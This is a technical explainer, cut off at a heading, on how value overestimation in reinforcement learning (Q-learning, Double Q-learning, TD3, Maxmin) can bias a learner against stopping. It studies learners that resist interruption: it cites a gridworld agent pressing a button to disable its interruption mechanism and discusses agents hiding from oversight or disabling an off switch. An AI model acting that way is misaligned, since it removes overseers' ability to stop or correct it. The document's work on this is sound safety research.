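# Does value overestimation change how a reinforcement learner treats oversight and stopping?

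## What it means for a learner to value continuing over being stopped

In reinforcement learning, a program (called an "agent" or "learner") learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. The people running it sometimes need to switch it off or overrule it. How the learner behaves around these interventions depends partly on its estimates of the reward still to come, and common training methods make these estimates too high. One cause is maximization bias, the error of treating the largest of several noisy estimates as an estimate of the largest true value. The question is whether inflated estimates make a learner harder to stop, less ready to defer to a human, or more likely to drift into situations it has hardly explored.

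### Action values, and two ways to learn them

At each step, the learner takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a given state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. Below, that policy is the best one unless the text names another.

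*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, for no reward, and carry boxes for a reward of 1. Suppose that it collects these rewards at every step, that it can keep carrying once it is outside, and that γ is 0.9. (The rewards come from the paper. The rest of the set-up and the resulting values are illustrative.) Carrying for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so going out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 for a robot still inside. Sorting one more box and then going out is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7, and sorting for ever is worth only 6. A robot outside can also come back in for no reward, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

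The robot does not start with these numbers. It has to learn them, and two classic rules for doing so are Q-learning and Sarsa. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Then:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the step size, max Q(s′, ·) is the largest estimate among the actions available in s′, and a′ is the action the learner takes next. The update target is the reward plus the discounted future term, and each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it. Because the target contains an estimate, both rules bootstrap, meaning they build estimates from other estimates.

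Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of always choosing the action that looks best, even while the learner does something else, such as exploring at random. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the behaviour the learner actually follows, including random moves. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the standard guarantees for learners that store values in a table. Q-learning converges to the true optimal values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. Sarsa does too if its exploration also fades away. Overestimation therefore occurs before the values converge, or in learners that replace the table with a neural network and lose the guarantee.

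Many modern systems are actor-critics, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, or when the critic gives it a high value.

### Three things called stopping

A learner can end the episode by its own action. For example, the robot might have a docking action that gives a reward of 7 and finishes the day's work. The update target for docking is just 7, because no future rewards follow it.

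An outside event, such as somebody cutting the power, can also end the episode. This is ordinary termination, so the target is again the reward alone. Murphy writes the rule with a flag that multiplies the future term by zero whenever the next state is terminal. The action just before the power cut therefore gets no credit for future reward, and if power cuts tend to follow one action, the learner comes to value that action less.

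Training runs often cut episodes short only to reset the simulator and gather more varied experience. Engineers call this truncation. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when a time limit is not part of the task, the learning target should still include the estimated value of the future, as if the episode had continued. The paper describing *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for training environments, illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the learner should optimise for exactly that number of laps, but if it is a truncation, the learner has reason to drive as though the race will continue.

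The choice changes behaviour a great deal. Pardo and colleagues trained an actor-critic method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the time limit was a real end and the learner could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance. When the target kept its future term at the time limit, a learner trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The distinction is now routine. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, uses a future value of zero at termination and a supplied estimate at truncation. A target can also include a stop that never happened. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator keeps running after the learner breaks a safety constraint, but the update multiplies the future term by a factor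 below one, as if the episode had partly ended.

The remaining kind of stopping is override, in which a human or a rule replaces the learner's action and the episode goes on. Orseau and Armstrong model interruption as a policy that the operator temporarily imposes on the learner. Rewards keep arriving, so the target keeps a future term. For that term, Q-learning uses the largest estimate in the new state, whatever the human does there, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that the human imposed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that Sarsa's use of the imposed action is a design choice, since a version of Sarsa can instead use the action that its own policy would have picked.

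The table gives the target for "go outside" when the robot has just stepped out and all its estimates are correct. The figures come from the warehouse arithmetic above.

| What happens once the robot is outside | Q-learning target | Sarsa target |
|---|---|---|
| It carries boxes | 9 | 9 |
| A power cut, treated as termination | 0 | 0 |
| A power cut, treated as truncation | 9 | 9 |
| A human makes it come back in | 9 | 7.29 |

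In Orseau and Armstrong's example, it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If this happens on half of the robot's steps outside, Sarsa's value for going out settles at about 5.2, below the 6 it can get from sorting forever, so the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning keeps its values of 9 and 8.7, as long as it updates the value of the action the robot actually took. This is an example of what Orseau and Armstrong call safe interruptibility, which means that interruptions during training do not change the policy the learner converges to.

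### The cost of interruption

A learner's continuation value is the value of continuing from its present state under the best available actions. Its loss from an interruption is the continuation value minus the value of whatever follows the interruption.

For the robot outside, the continuation value is 10. If somebody switches it off for good, it loses all 10. If somebody makes it come inside and then leaves it alone, its continuation value is 8.1, so it loses 1.9. It loses nothing if a human forces it out of the door when it was about to go out anyway. The loss can also be negative, which means that interruption leaves the learner better off. Pardo and colleagues describe a toy problem in which a learner can jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap that then gives it a reward of −1 at every step until time runs out. With five steps left in the trap and no discounting, continuing is worth −5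 and being switched off is worth 0, so a learner that could switch itself off would gain 5 by doing so.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) note in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if shutdown brings a return of zero, a learner can do better by preventing shutdown if it expects positive reward from carrying on, or by causing it if it expects negative reward. It is indifferent only if the reward it expects is exactly zero.

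Assigning a value of zero to being switched off is a convention, and it can determine whether the robot loses or gains by being switched off. If we subtract 1.2 from every reward the robot can earn while running, every value of carrying on forever falls by 12. The robot still prefers carrying boxes to sorting them by the same margin, but carrying is now worth −2, so the robot would gain 2 by being switched off. It would still lose 1.9 by being made to come inside, because −2 minus −3.9 is 1.9. An amount added equally to all future values cancels out when we calculate the loss from an override, but not when we calculate the loss from a termination. Overestimation also adds to future values, though seldom equally.

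### Attitude as a pattern of choices

A learner's attitude to being stopped means what it does. The term doesn't imply that the learner has feelings or any concept of death or authority. It covers four kinds of choice.

One question is whether the learner stops when stopping is better. If the outside door is locked, the robot can only sort or dock. Docking now is worth 7, and sorting one more box before docking is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9, so a robot that keeps sorting is making a mistake by the measure of its own reward.

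Another measure is how much reward the learner will give up to avoid interruption. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld, a small maze of square cells, to test this. The learner loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. On the way it must pass through a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button disables the mechanism but lies off the direct path. On a route of about ten steps, a learner that gets through earns roughly 40 points and one that is held ends near −100. Because the learner is held half the time, disabling the mechanism gains it about 70 points on average, far more than it loses on the few extra steps to the button. The team trained two deep reinforcement learners in this maze. One learned to press the button and the other did not, so how much a learner will give up to avoid interruption differs between algorithms.

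A learner may also have the option of leaving a decision to a human. Its deference is whether it takes that option or acts first. When a learner values being stopped over continuing, the risk is that it will provoke interventions rather than resist them. Orseau and Armstrong count both seeking and preventing interruption as failures.

It can be hard to infer a learner's attitude to oversight from its behaviour. A robot may stay away from a supervised corridor because the supervisor is there, or because the corridor leads nowhere useful. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm avoids interventions only if the policy it produces depends on what the interventions are. Testing for this therefore means comparing the same algorithm trained with and without the interventions. They also distinguish between choosing an action that avoids triggering an intervention at the current step and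 steering towards situations where interventions constrain the agent less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance.

So far, we have assumed that the learner's value estimates are correct. The main theorems on interruption make much the same assumption, since they describe learners whose estimates have already converged. Research on overestimation has mostly measured how the error affects scores. The two literatures have developed largely separately, so we must assemble two hypotheses from both, partly by calculating from published numbers.

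The first hypothesis is that overestimation makes a learner exaggerate how much value it would lose by being interrupted. This happens whenever the error in its estimate of the value of continuing is larger than the error in its estimate of the value of what follows the interruption. In the locked warehouse, overestimating the value of sorting by 0.2 is enough to make the robot sort one more box instead of docking. If the error persists, the robot makes the same choice at every step, so it never docks and collects 6 instead of 7.

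The second hypothesis is that overestimation draws learners towards states and actions they have hardly explored. When data are scarce, estimates can be much too high or too low, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one that is too high. Interruptions can make data scarcer, because a robot that someone always turns back at the door collects no experience of the yard.

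## How learned values come to be too high

A learned value is an overestimate if it exceeds the true value on average over many training runs. Random errors in the estimate for any single action cancel over many runs. But when the learner takes the largest of several estimates, as Q-learning does in every update, the errors no longer cancel, and this causes maximization bias.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

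Suppose a learner has two actions, both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger estimate is −1 only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so its average is 0.5.

The general argument is just as short. Let X₁, …, X_M be unbiased estimates of the true values q₁, …, q_M of M actions. The largest estimate is never smaller than the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least the average for that action, which is the action's true value. Since this holds for every action, it holds for the best one:

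E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ] = max qᵢ

The two sides are equal only if one of the best actions has the highest estimate every time. Related errors are known as the winner's curse in auctions and the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias is in a simple case. All M actions are equally good, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −τ and τ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest of M such draws averages M/(M+1). Stretching the scale to run from −τ to τ turns this into τ(M−1)/(M+1). The update target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so a single target is too high by

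γτ(M−1)/(M+1)

With γ at 0.95, that is 0.32τ for 2 actions, 0.78τ for 10 and 0.94τ for 171, the number of actions in the roulette game in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010). With 171 estimates, at least one is almost always close to its upper limit.

Maximization bias is largest when actions are equally good. When the warehouse robot is inside, it can go out (worth 9) or sort one more box first (worth 8.7). If its estimates are wrong by up to 0.5 either way, the higher estimate averages about 0.06 above 9. The excess would be 0.17 if the two actions were equally good. Outside, carrying boxes is worth 10 and coming in is worth 8.1, so errors of that size can't reverse the order and there is no maximization bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games with few good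 moves.

The bias therefore differs from state to state. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADDQ* that these local differences can make a worse action look better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves a lower bound on overestimation for errors from any source, including errors that are not uniformly distributed or independent. If all M actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(M−1)). With ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, that is at least a third. Some overestimation is guaranteed under these conditions, because errors that sum to zero but are not all zero must include a positive one. The typical bias grows with the number of actions, but the bound shrinks because it describes the best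 case, in which one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high.

### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Bootstrapping carries this bias into later targets. If one step adds a bias of c and the next state's values are already too high by b, the new target is too high by c + γb. When the same noise recurs in every state, the total bias approaches c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ) over many steps.

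At γ = 0.95, bootstrapping eventually multiplies the one-step overestimate by 20. The limit is about 6.3τ for 2 actions, 15.5τ for 10 and 18.8τ for 171. About half of it builds up over 14 steps and 90% over 45. A longer horizon raises the limit, which reaches 81τ for 10 actions at γ = 0.99. These totals are calculated from Thrun and Schwartz's formula, not measured. The calculation assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that the noise never fades, so it shows how strongly bootstrapping can amplify a small error but doesn't predict what a given learner will do.

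Thrun and Schwartz used the same accumulation to show that overestimation can reverse the order of states. In their model the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so correct values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from it. Overestimation grows with distance because more maximizations separate a distant state from the goal. If every step adds the worst-case bias, states further from the goal get higher values than nearer ones whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + τ(M−1)/(M+1)). With five actions (M = 5) and errors of up to 0.1 (τ = 0.1), this threshold is 0.9375.

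Even one overestimated update can do harm on a long path, because neighbouring states differ little in value. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions, errors must stay below 0.0094, less than 1% of the goal reward, whatever the discount factor.

They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for each collision. The best-performing method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be higher than 1.

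### Where the noise comes from in deep learning

When values are stored in a table, the noise comes from random rewards and transitions, and it fades as the learner gathers data. A neural network adds approximation error. The same parameters produce the values of many states, so an update that corrects one state's value also shifts others, and some error may remain however long training lasts.

Van Hasselt and colleagues isolated this source of overestimation in an example with no randomness. They took a range of states and gave all ten actions in each state the same true value. For each action, they fitted a polynomial curve to exact values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the sampled points but strayed further from the true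 values between them. This made the overestimation worse, which suggests that a larger network may not reduce it.

Actor-critics have another source. Many tasks, such as controlling a robot's joints, have a continuous range of actions, so the learner can't compare them all and take the maximum. Instead, training adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also leads to overestimation, under fairly mild conditions. Imagine two identical actors that each take one small training step. The real actor follows the critic, and a hypothetical one follows the true values. The critic then rates the real actor's actions at least as highly as the hypothetical actor's, while by the true values the hypothetical actor's actions are at least as good. If the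 critic does not undervalue the hypothetical actor's actions on average, we get a chain:

critic's value of the real actor's actions
≥ critic's value of the hypothetical actor's actions
≥ true value of the hypothetical actor's actions
≥ true value of the real actor's actions

The critic therefore overestimates the actions that the actor takes. The excess from one step may be tiny, but it compounds. When the critic assigns too high a value to a poor action, training makes the actor choose that action more often, and the critic's next targets include the inflated value.

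In actor-critic methods, the critic usually learns much as Sarsa does, with no explicit maximum in its target. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, tested how much this reduces overestimation. In a small problem with values stored in a table, they added random noise to the next state's values whenever they computed a target. The estimates settled above the true optimum with Q-learning targets, but the noise had little effect with Sarsa-style targets. The Q-learning version learned faster, so they proposed starting with it and gradually shifting to the Sarsa version.

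However, the test leaves out the actor's part in overestimation. The noise was fresh at each update and entered only the targets, so the actor had nothing to exploit. A neural critic's errors persist between updates, and training can steer the actor towards them. Sarsa can also overestimate values, because its target is the same as Q-learning's if its policy always picks the action with the highest estimate.

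### Measuring the error

Researchers measure overestimation by comparing a learner's value estimates with the discounted reward it later collects. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had recently reached human-level scores on many Atari games. They trained it from screen pixels for 200 million frames per game, averaged its highest action values over test phases of 125,000 steps, and compared that average with what its best policy earned.

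DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and scores dropped as the overestimation began. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues made a similar measurement for DDPG, then a leading actor-critic method, on two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During a million steps of training, they averaged the critic's values over 10,000 states and estimated the true value from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critic's values were clearly too high on both robots.

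Such comparisons can detect errors in predicting the learner's reward, but not errors in what the designers chose to reward. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers reward it for carrying boxes outside and forget that rain damages it. If carrying will earn a reward of 10, a critic that values it at 10 is accurate, even though the reward is misspecified. A critic that values it at 12 overestimates. A better estimation method would bring the 12 down to 10, but the robot would still have no reason to avoid the rain. Rewriting the reward would change the true values but leave the maximization bias in place.

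### Corrections that can overshoot

To remedy maximization bias, Van Hasselt splits the learner's experience into two parts and uses them to make two separate sets of estimates, A and B. The learner chooses the action with the highest A-estimate, then uses that action's B-estimate as its value. Errors in the B-estimates don't affect the choice, so on average the result equals the true value of the chosen action. This average can't exceed the value of the best action, and it is lower if the learner sometimes chooses a worse one.

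The correction can therefore turn overestimation into underestimation. For the robot inside the warehouse, with errors of up to 0.5 in both sets, A's estimates rank sorting above going out about a quarter of the time, although sorting is worth 0.3 less. This makes the double estimate average 0.07 below the true value of 9, while the single estimate was 0.06 above it. If the two actions were equally good, either choice would be correct and the double estimate would be unbiased.

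Double Q-learning applies this idea with two tables. At each step the learner picks one table at random to update. If it picks A, the update is

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

where a* is the action with the highest value in Q_A(s′, ·). For table B, the roles are reversed. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the true optimal values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning.

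He also tried the method on a small grid where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. It seems to have ranked the actions better without estimating their values much more accurately.

#### Double DQN

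DQN already has a second set of values in its "target network", a copy of the main network that supplies the learning targets and stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time to keep learning stable. In Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used the main network to choose the next action and the copy to value it. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The value estimates also came much closer to the true values in the plotted games.

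The gains were uneven. A count of the published scores shows Double DQN ahead in 30 games, behind in 18 and level in one. The score rose from 17% to 397% in Double Dunk but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

#### The minimum of two critics

The same trick did little for actor-critics. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the actor changed so slowly that the current network and its delayed copy made nearly the same errors. Their method, TD3, instead trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the target for both:

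y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the actor's next action plus a little random noise, which stops the target from depending on a narrow peak in the critic's values. TD3 also updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics' errors have time to shrink.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the minimum mattered by removing it and keeping the rest of the algorithm. The average return fell from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d and from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a four-legged robot. It rose slightly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 9,533 to 9,793.

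Taking the lower of two critics' values biases the estimate downward. If the critics' errors are independent, spread evenly between −τ and τ, and unrelated to the choice of a′, the lower value averages τ/3 below the truth. At γ = 0.95, this makes each target 0.32τ too low, which is as much as Q-learning with two actions would make it too high, and bootstrapping can increase the error to 6.3τ. In a real learner, the actor also exploits the critics' errors, which pushes values up, so the net bias could go either way.

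Fujimoto and colleagues accepted the risk of undervaluing actions because an actor tends to avoid undervalued actions, so training does not reinforce the error as it does for overvalued ones. Low values can still spread through the targets, however, because bootstrapping carries bias in either direction back to earlier states, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*.

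Researchers disagree about whether TD3 overestimates or underestimates values in practice. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites three studies that found underestimation. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies to support the view that TD3 and the related method SAC still overestimate. Both views may be right for different tasks, since the two opposing pressures on the estimates can balance differently from task to task.

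#### Maxmin's N estimates

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the strength of the correction adjustable. Their learner keeps N estimates of every action's value. It takes the lowest of the N for each action, and then the highest of these minimums across the actions. Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, the bias of one target is

γτ(1 − 2t), where t = [M × (M−1) × … × 1] / [(M + 1/N) × (M−1 + 1/N) × … × (1 + 1/N)]

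When N = 1, the formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's. As N grows, the bias falls below zero and approaches −γτ. The table gives the bias for γ = 0.95, calculated from the formula, in multiples of τ.

| Number of estimates (N) | 2 actions | 10 actions | 171 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 8 | −0.64 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

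Four estimates remove the bias almost exactly when there are ten equally good actions, but they cause marked underestimation when there are two such actions and leave half of the overestimation when there are 171. The number of near-best actions varies from state to state, so a single learner may meet all of these cases, and then no one value of N is right everywhere. The table also holds τ fixed, but in practice the N estimates share the data, so each becomes noisier as N rises.

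Lan and colleagues showed that overestimation and underestimation can each help or hurt. Their test problem begins with a choice between ending the episode at once for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with eight actions. Each action gives the same average reward, plus noise of up to 1 either way. When the average was +0.1, which made moving on the better choice, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and Double Q-learning underestimated so much that it settled on the wrong one. When the average was −0.1, all the methods found the best policy and Double Q-learning was fastest.

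### What remains in recent work

More data reduces the bias only slowly, even in a table. Döring and colleagues studied a learner that moves to a state with k actions, whose random rewards all have the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. After it has tried each action N times, its value for moving there is still too high by at least

γσ√(ln k) / √(π N ln 2)

For ten actions, σ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives a bound of about 0.1 after 100 tries of each action. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 9,500 tries of each. Halving the bias always takes four times as much data, so options with noisy outcomes stay overvalued for longer than predictable ones.

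Double DQN, the standard correction for overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, leaves much of the bias in place. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained it on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, and found that it overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. This is probably because the target network is an older copy of the main network, so the two make similar errors.

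Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions on different samples of experience and used each to value the actions chosen by the other. This method reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. The two functions shared most of a network, so their errors were still partly alike. When each had its own network, the estimates often fell below the true values, and the gain in typical score over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. On a subset of 11 games, also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. Making the estimators more independent reduces maximization bias, but it can also make each of them learn less well.

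Overestimation is a harder problem for teams of learners, because the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit of σ√(2N ln A) on the maximization bias for N agents with A actions each, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Going from one agent to four therefore doubles the limit. The derivation assumes an independent error for every joint action. Most such systems violate this assumption because they compute the joint value from each agent's own values. If each agent's values carry independent noise and the joint value is their sum, the biases add up and the total grows in proportion to N.

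Li and colleagues also measured the error in QMIX, a widely used method for training teams, on combat tasks from the video game StarCraft. QMIX's estimates rose well above the rewards the team later collected. To correct this, Li and colleagues replaced the value of the single best joint action with a weighted average over similar joint actions. The change lowered the error and, in a battle of eight units against nine, raised the median win rate from 69% to 97%.

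Another approach, used by Gao and colleagues, is to subtract from the value estimate a penalty that grows with the critic's uncertainty. They warn that too large a penalty can make a better but unfamiliar action look worse than a familiar one. In their example, the familiar action is worth 1 and overestimated by 0.01, while the unfamiliar one is worth 2 and overestimated by 0.1. Subtracting penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 gives 1 and 1.6, so the better action still scores higher, contrary to their conclusion. The warning is sound, but in this example the penalty on the unfamiliar action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the choice.

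## Why overestimation counts against choosing to stop

Overestimation usually doesn't inflate the value of an action that ends the episode, because that action's update target contains no estimate of the future. This counts against stopping when the values of other actions are inflated. A common reply to worries about overestimation is that a learner chooses by comparing actions, but this makes the error harmless only if it is equal for every action, as when every value is too high by 5 and the ranking stays the same.

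### A shared error that doesn't cancel

Suppose a learner overestimates the value of every state it can continue to by the same amount, b. The target for each continuing action is then too high by γb. These errors cancel when the learner compares one continuing action with another. The target for stopping is the stopping reward alone, so the estimate for stopping stays correct, and the learner overestimates the value of continuing relative to stopping by γb.

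Let S be the value of stopping, C the true value of continuing, and B the error in the learned value of continuing. A learner that picks the highest estimate wrongly refuses to stop when

C < S < C + B

Continuing is the right choice if S is below C, and stopping still looks better if S is above C + B. The learner therefore wrongly refuses to stop only when S is between C and C + B, and each wrong refusal loses S − C, which is less than B.

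However, the robot can refuse to stop repeatedly. In the locked warehouse, sorting one more box before docking lowers its return by only 0.1, but never docking lowers it by 1. In this kind of problem, the loss from delaying one step is always (1 − γ) times the loss from never stopping. If an error large enough to hide the smaller loss persists, the robot never docks and incurs the larger one.

Bootstrapping also enlarges the error once the robot starts refusing. Suppose that every target for sorting is too high by c. While docking has the higher estimate, the target for sorting contains docking's exact value of 7. Sorting is then valued at 6.9 + c, and the error can't grow. If c exceeds 0.1, sorting has the higher estimate, and its targets contain its own inflated value. With a reward of 0.6 per box and γ at 0.9, that value settles at (0.6 + c)/(1 − 0.9), or 6 + 10c. With c at 0.2, the robot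 values sorting at 8 and turns down any docking reward below that, although sorting for ever earns only 6. (These figures are calculations for an invented example, not measurements.)

The result depends on how engineers record the stop. If they record docking as a truncation, the target for docking includes an estimate of future value, and the shared error again affects both options. Engineers usually treat a chosen stop as final. For example, *Solving optimal stopping problems with Deep Q-learning* (Ery and Michel, 2021) sets all rewards and action values to zero after the last stop.

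### The roulette experiment

In one of the experiments that introduced Double Q-learning, van Hasselt tested ordinary Q-learning on a problem of this kind. A roulette player has 170 ways to bet a dollar and can also walk away. Almost every bet pays back about $0.947 on average, a loss of about $0.053, and one bet is slightly worse. After each bet the player returns to the same state, regardless of how much money is left. Walking away pays $0 and ends the game, so it is the best action. The discount factor is 0.95.

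In each trial, the learner updated all 171 action values. Van Hasselt tried two step sizes, both of which shrank with n, the number of updates an action had received. After 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n (a "linear" rate), Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With 1/n^0.8 (a "polynomial" rate), it valued them at between $9.58 and $9.64. The true value of a typical bet is −$0.053 if the player then walks away.

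The errors are almost uniform, with a spread of only 4 to 6 cents. They do little harm to the choice among bets, since nearly all the bets are equally bad. But a player who follows these values never walks away. Van Hasselt reports the values and not the resulting play, but the choice follows directly from them.

A single win is enough to start the inflation. A bet on one number wins once in 38 spins and gains $35. Because the first update has a step size of 1, a bet that wins on the first trial gets a value of $35. In the second trial, every bet's target includes 0.95 × 35 = $33.25, while the target for walking away remains $0.

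The learner had tried every bet 100,000 times, so lack of experience doesn't explain the error. Van Hasselt distinguishes overestimation from deliberate optimism, in which the learner starts with high values for untried actions so that it will try them. The starting value of $0 was already optimistic, because every bet is worth less than that. Q-learning then moved the values much further from the truth as it gathered data.

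The loss from acting on these values is much smaller than the error in them. Betting forever loses $0.053 per spin, or $0.053/0.05 = $1.05 after discounting. With linear rates, the learner values betting forever at $22.65 when it is worth −$1.05, and it loses $1.05 by not walking away.

Double Q-learning converged much faster on the same game, with no significant underestimation, as one would expect when the bets are almost equally good.

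Van Hasselt's small grid problem also rewards finishing. Any action in the goal square gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while each earlier step gives −1 on average, so every detour lowers the reward per step. Q-learning's lower reward on this grid therefore means it took longer to finish than Double Q-learning. In preliminary experiments with higher discount factors, Q-learning did even worse, while Double Q-learning hardly changed. A higher discount factor gives bootstrapped errors more weight, so one would expect this result if those errors were delaying the finish.

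### How long the roulette error takes to fade

Q-learning with a table eventually converges to the correct values, so the roulette player should learn to walk away. Van Hasselt did not calculate how long this would take, but his published values allow a rough estimate. The calculation below ignores fresh noise and gives all the bets the same value, q.

While q is positive, the target for a bet is −0.0526 + 0.95q. An update with step size α therefore changes q by

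−α(0.05q + 0.0526)

This moves q towards −1.05, the value of betting forever. Each trial multiplies the distance between q and −1.05 by 1 − 0.05α. Walking away becomes the action with the highest estimated value once q falls below zero.

With a step size of 1/n, the distance shrinks in proportion to n^−0.05. Walking away looks best once the distance has fallen from 22.65 + 1.05 = 23.70 to 1.05, a factor of about 22.5. That takes 22.5^20, or about 10^27, times as many trials. Starting from 100,000 trials, the learner would need about 10^32. After a billion trials, it would still value each bet at about $13.90.

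With a step size of 1/n^0.8, the distance after n trials is its value at 100,000 trials multiplied by exp[−0.25(n^0.2 − 10)]. To fall from 10.66 to 1.05, a factor of about 10.1, n^0.2 must reach about 19.3, which takes roughly 2.7 million trials. The choice of step size therefore determines whether the wait is merely long or too long for any learner to complete.

Fresh noise would lengthen both waits because each target uses the highest estimate among the bets, not the average. If the highest estimate stays m dollars above the average, the highest estimate settles at (m − 0.0526)/0.05 dollars. Walking away can therefore look best only once m is below about 5.3 cents, the average loss on a bet.

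Deep learning systems often use a constant step size, which removes old errors quickly but keeps adding new noise. At a step size of 0.1, the roulette player would lose its initial overestimate within several hundred trials if there were no new noise. But random wins and losses alone would give the estimate for each single-number bet a standard deviation of about $1.32. The highest of these estimates would usually be more than a dollar above the average, so the player would keep betting indefinitely.

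### Option exercise as a test of stopping

Finance offers more realistic stopping problems in which researchers know the best rule or can bound how much it earns. An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. The holder of a Bermudan option can exercise this right on one of several dates up to a final date, called maturity. At each date, the holder compares the payoff from exercising now with the continuation value.

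In the standard models, exercising an option doesn't affect the asset's price. Researchers can therefore simulate thousands of price paths, train a stopping rule on some of them and measure what it earns on the rest.

Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, used least-squares regression to estimate the continuation value from simulated paths. Their method works backwards from maturity. If the payoff at a given date is at least as high as the estimated continuation value, it records the payoff. Otherwise it records the discounted amount the path actually goes on to earn. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2001) instead proposed recording the larger of the payoff and the estimated continuation value.

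Herrera, Krach and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimal Stopping via Randomized Neural Networks* that the two rules differ in where an error can enter. Longstaff and Schwartz use the estimate only to make the decision. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also put it into the target for the previous date, as Q-learning does. Woo, Liu and Choi (2018), in *Leave-One-Out Least Square Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing American Options*, cite three earlier studies that found a significantly higher bias with Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's rule.

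#### What a method reports and what its rule earns

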